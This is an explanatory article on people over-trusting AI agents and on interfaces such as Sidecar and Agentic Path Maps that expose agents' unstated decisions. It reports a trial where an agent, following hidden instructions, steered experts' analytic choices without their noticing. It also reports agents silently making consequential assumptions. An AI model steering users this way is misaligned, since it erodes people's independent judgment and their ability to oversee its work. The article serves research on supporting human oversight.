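They mostly used chatbots rather than agents, so they could still read a chatbot's errors before acting on them. But developers describe a similar trade-off. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the respondents agreed that agents reduced their workload but also found at least five of ten supervision activities very demanding. People have a strong reason to keep using a tool that saves them that much work, even when they can't keep up with the checking.

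Doubt doesn't necessarily make people check. A medical student in Beacock and colleagues' study asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. He laughed it off, saying "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," and became no more cautious.

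## Sidecar and Agentic Path Maps: showing what an agent decided

A user can check everything an agent reports and still miss a decision it made along the way. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher confirms that the price matches the aquarium's website and tells the agent to buy the tickets. When the class arrives, it owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that every child lived in the state. The teacher had no reason to think about residency when approving the purchase.

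In cases like this, an agent has more autonomy than its user realises. In late 2026, two research teams published interfaces meant to correct the user's impression. Sidecar lists an agent's decisions while it is still working, and Agentic Path Maps show afterwards what the agent would have found if it had decided differently.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

Experts also let agents make decisions for them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) describes a trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from an invented farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it.

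*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis, each with two defensible options. Participants could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could include all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the service, and count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. They also chose between two statistical methods. Such choices can change the answer. For example, if the service mainly helped large farms, it would look better when those farms counted for more.

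Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent's hidden instructions told it to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions. A coin flip determined that option, so participants who ignored the agent would have chosen it about half the time. Switching the agent's preference from one option to the other changed the share of people who chose a given option by 72 percentage points. Even people who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon it when the agent disagreed than when it agreed.

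The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference there shifted people's choices by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If this result holds up, an agent could largely settle a policy question by influencing what people measure, without persuading anyone about the policy itself.

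When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick's headline, they followed the agent without noticing, which goes further than the evidence. An analyst who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as the reason, whoever thought of it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or simply went along. In either case, a reader could not tell from the explanations how much the agent had contributed.

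Not all of this was over-trust. Both options were defensible, so a participant who followed the agent had not made a mistake. Participants also had good reason to rely on the agent for coding. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But participants relied on the agent just as heavily where its preference was arbitrary, which is poor functional specificity in Lee and See's sense.

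Research experience, education and self-rated expertise didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家, although a sample of 50 people is too small to rule out a modest effect. Expertise seems to help more when there is a mistake to find, because an expert can recognise invalid code but has no similar grounds for rejecting a reasonable argument for a reasonable option. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) followed 20 professionals who used an agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less of the test.

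The trial probably overstates how hard an ordinary agent pushes, because the researchers instructed it to favour one side. They also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though this can hardly explain a 72-point effect. The trial set the agent's preferences by coin flip, but if one model in ordinary use leans the same way for everyone, hundreds of analysts could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

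Reviewers are unlikely to notice from a finished report how much its conclusion depends on the agent's choices. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed the same research questions in different ways and reached opposing conclusions. Even so, 78% of their reports satisfied a majority of independent human experts, and 86% passed an AI review of their methods. Reviewers could have seen the effect of the agents' choices only by comparing reports.

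### How Sidecar finds decisions

Sidecar is designed to show users an agent's decisions early enough for them to object. Pu, Cai and colleagues developed it at the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, and describe it in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026). Kevin Pu also led the earlier experiment with a programming assistant that stepped in unasked.

The researchers first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Agents often took a few minutes to finish a task, which was too long to sit and watch but too short to start other work. Ten of the 12 often watched anyway in case the agent made a mistake, and one had stopped an agent after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the running log of the agent's reasoning unreadable. One participant who couldn't evaluate the agent's work at all said, "I basically trust it."

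Sidecar is a browser extension that adds a second chat beside the agent's own. When the user sends the agent a request, Sidecar collects the conversation, the agent's reasoning and any code or previews as they arrive. For video, it samples frames. A small, fast language model then searches this material to produce two kinds of cards. Decision cards describe choices the agent made that the user never specified. Explore cards suggest directions that neither the user nor the agent has considered yet.

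Suppose someone asks an agent to build a website for organising a potluck dinner. The agent has to decide how many dishes the guests should bring, so it invents a formula based on the number of guests. Sidecar lists this decision under the heading "Decisions worth reviewing". If the user clicks on it, a card opens with the code that contains the formula.

Until Sidecar has enough evidence to look for decisions, it offers suggestions based only on the user's request. It shows more cards as the wait gets longer and the agent does more, stops adding them while the user types to the agent, and removes outdated ones. The cards appear as small text that users can ignore. The researchers dropped an early version that displayed them more prominently because it grabbed people's attention, much as Clippy had.

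Sidecar can't change the agent's work. It can draft an instruction, but the user has to send it. Several testers valued this because they could try out half-formed ideas without an agent acting on them. Sidecar has little autonomy, but one tester said it was "almost like someone else is sitting next to me". An interface that exposes one agent's decisions can seem like another agent, and users may trust it too much, too. A card can be wrong or leave something out, and a user who reads the cards instead of the code won't notice.

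### What Sidecar changed

Sixteen employees of a large technology company tested Sidecar. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. Everyone did one task with Sidecar and one without, spending about 15 minutes on each, and then rated both experiences on a seven-point scale. The table shows the median ratings.

| Rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Attention felt fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
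| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All five differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The browser logs support the attention ratings. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs when they worked without Sidecar and 13% when they used it, although the waits were about equally long.

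The doubling of mental demand is a drawback. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking because it was about their own project, but they also had to interpret the suggestions and relate them to the agent's progress. One person was still following up a suggestion when the next appeared, and described a loop of "thinking ahead on the step that you're thinking ahead on". Users who find this tiring may start to ignore the cards, as Claude Code's users did with approval prompts.

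Six participants used Sidecar to discover decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised that they wanted something else and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person hadn't really understood what the agent was doing until the finished interface appeared.

Participants opened 45 of the 112 cards and suggestions (40%). Even an irrelevant suggestion could prompt a useful idea. When Sidecar suggested giving the dogs in a restaurant advertisement more personality, one tester rejected the idea but then thought of ending the advertisement with the restaurant's logo. Other cards concerned decisions that people were happy to leave to the agent. A designer didn't care which algorithm the agent had picked, but would have liked to know where it got the spacing and the font. Sidecar therefore needs to identify both the choices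 a user left unspecified and which of them matter to that user.

The test is decent evidence that people paid more attention to the agent's work, but much weaker evidence of better calibration. It measured where people looked and how they felt, not whether they accepted fewer bad decisions or produced better results. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, and an hour was too short to see whether that interest would last.

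### Showing the analyses an agent did not run

Sidecar can show a user that an agent chose a formula, but not how much the choice mattered. Agentic Path Maps show this by including the results of the alternatives. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, published the design in November 2026 and tested it on data analysis, where different choices produce different numbers.

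In the map, each column is one complete analysis and each row is a possible choice, such as whether to adjust for gender. Marks in the column show which choices that analysis includes, and its result appears at the top. The user can click a choice to read the reasons for it. The choices hardly matter if all the results are similar, but the answer depends on them if some results are positive and others negative.

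The researchers tested the map with 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. The participants considered two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and what affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. For each question, an AI agent had carried out nine defensible analyses designed by human experts, with results ranging from negative to positive.

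Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and a map for the other. The single analysis always had the highest or lowest of the nine results. Participants gave an estimate before they saw anything and another afterwards.

### Weight of advice

The main measure of over-reliance was weight of advice, which compares how far a person's estimate moved with how far it would have moved if they had adopted the displayed result completely:

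weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate).

Suppose that someone first guesses that an effect is 10%. An agent reports 30%, and the person changes their estimate to 25%. The weight of advice is

(25 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.75.

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the agent, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its result. The researchers counted a high weight as over-reliance because the displayed result was the most extreme of nine equally defensible ones. In other cases a high weight may be justified, such as when the advice comes from an expert.

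When participants saw a map, they gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight on average, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. In the example, the weight would fall from 0.75 to 0.47, and the person's final estimate would be 19.4% instead of 25%. Participants' final estimates were also closer to the median of the nine analyses with a map than without one.

The map added about 138 seconds of review time. On nine-point scales, people also rated the task 0.67 points more complex and the presentation 0.41 points harder to follow.

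Two predictions had little support. The researchers expected people who saw several results to give a wider range of plausible values, but the range grew by only about 2% of the scale, with a 74% probability that it grew at all. They also expected an increase in productive mental effort, the kind that helps people learn, but it rose by just 0.18 points out of nine, with an 82% probability of a real increase. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these probabilities instead of declaring that either prediction passed or failed.

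The first of these weak results matters more for calibration. Someone who learns that equally good analyses disagree even about the direction of an effect should become less certain. On average, though, participants moved towards the middle of the results without becoming much less certain. Seven said they had become less certain, but others looked for the one correct analysis, and one chose the result closest to their existing beliefs.

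The fall in weight of advice is convincing for this experiment, although the researchers made an unplanned decision to remove values below −0.5 or above 1.5 because some participants gave very unlikely estimates. A more important limitation is that the single result was always extreme. A real agent will often return a typical result, and the experiment doesn't show whether a map would then make people doubt a good answer.

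Without the map, people rarely thought of alternatives. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a different variable or model, and ten more wanted to change one but didn't say how. Full access to an agent's code would therefore not be enough for most users to notice what else the agent could have done.

Three results may be enough to solve this problem. Participants who saw nine results gave an extreme result only slightly less weight than those who saw three did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Running fewer alternatives would also save computing time, which the researchers didn't measure.

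Some participants wanted the map to show which analysis the AI recommended. This would make the map easier to use, but Anthropic's trial suggests that many people would simply follow the recommendation. A designer could show the recommendation only after users have chosen an analysis.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes reducing the same information to one number, the m-value, which is the probability that a reasonable analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, AI agents run and record many plausible analyses. For a study of immigration, 13.5% of the human researchers' analyses had m-values below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if they had chosen their methods the way the agents did. An m-value takes seconds to read, but it doesn't show which choice made the result unusual.

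The earlier rule for when a question is worth asking gives an idea of when a map is worth 138 seconds, or 2.3 minutes. Suppose that 10% of an agent's results rest on an assumption that doesn't suit the user, and that the map helps the user catch 60% of these. It then saves time if each bad assumption costs more than

2.3 / (0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 38 minutes.

A flawed policy analysis could easily cost that much, but a small surcharge at an aquarium might not. The map also has to appear before the agent does anything irreversible. The teacher needed to see the non-resident price before the agent bought the tickets.

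### Doubting the wrong answers without doubting the right ones

An interface can reduce over-trust by making people doubt everything, but this is a poor solution. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot is right 80% of the time, and users who reject its answer get the question right half the time. Users who rejected every answer would be right 50% of the time, instead of the 80% they would get by accepting every answer.

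| Users' reaction | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Users' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Doubt about everything | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Doubt mainly about wrong answers | 88% | 50% | 80% |

General doubt reduces over-reliance but leaves users worse off, because they reject many more right answers than wrong ones. With these figures, general doubt would help only if the chatbot were wrong more than half the time. To show that a design corrects over-trust, an experiment has to measure how people respond to both good and bad output. Neither the Sidecar test nor the Path Maps test did this. Both interfaces do give people specific reasons for doubt, which should make it easier to doubt selectively.

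### Saying "I'm not sure"

A simpler method is for a system to say when it is uncertain. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often, and gave more accurate answers themselves. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were less likely to accept its wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

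Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The word "I" may have made the difference, but this result doesn't prove it. In the experiments by Cohn and colleagues, "I" had little consistent effect on trust. In an admission of doubt, "I" may make clear who lacks the knowledge, while "It's not clear" could mean that nobody knows.

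Uncertain wording takes almost no time to read. Its value depends on whether it appears mainly with wrong answers, and a system that hedges every answer produces the general doubt in the table. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even though the answers were no better. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that stated uncertainty can correct over-trust if the model's confidence is reliable.

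Showing a confidence level helps much less with hidden choices. The aquarium agent could have been certain, and correct, about its price for a class of state residents. In Anthropic's trial, the agent could honestly have reported confidence in either statistical method. A confidence level indicates how likely an answer is to be right for the question as the agent understood it, so it doesn't help if the agent misunderstood what users needed.

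### Making users think first

Designers can also slow people down deliberately. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of doing this with 199 people, such as asking for their own decision before showing the AI's or making them wait for its advice. These methods reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Such designs can therefore irritate people as well as take up their time, and a company could lose users by adopting the most effective one.

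According to IT之家, the researchers behind Anthropic's trial suggest that an agent should ask for the user's view first or present the best case for both sides. Their results raise doubts about the first suggestion, since people often gave up a position they had already taken when the agent disagreed. In the Path Maps experiment, participants also recorded an estimate before they saw results, but a single extreme result still moved them more than a map did.

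Asking analysts for their preference first may still be useful because it leaves a record. An analyst who wrote down a preference for yield per hectare but then reported yield per unit of cost can see that they changed their mind, and can ask whether they were persuaded by a good argument or merely deferred to the agent. Presenting both sides is more promising for preventing deference because it also gives people an argument against the agent's choice. But it takes longer to read, and an agent that argues equally well for a good option and a bad one could make people doubt the good one.

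### Reasoning that impresses without informing

Many AI products show a running account of the model's reasoning, which can raise trust without helping anyone judge the work. In their review of earlier research, Pu and colleagues describe the "labor illusion", in which visible signs of computation make people rate the output more highly regardless of its quality. Displayed reasoning can therefore act as an agency cue, much like a confident voice.

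Reading the reasoning carefully may not solve the problem. Pu and colleagues cite work by Fernandes and others, which found that long reasoning traces could make people perform worse and left them poor judges of their own performance. Most of the agent users they interviewed couldn't follow the traces either. Reading a trace takes a lot of time, and the user may finish with more trust in the agent but no better idea of where it went wrong.

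Explanations written for users have a similar weakness. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself, because these features gave them something to check.

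Sidecar uses the same reasoning traces but picks out individual decisions and links each to its evidence. A card that quotes the agent's code is more reliable than one that quotes only its reasoning, because the code shows what the software will do. But even a short, accurate account of the agent's reasoning covers only the path it took. In the aquarium example, the teacher reviewed the agent's actions, and they all matched the website.
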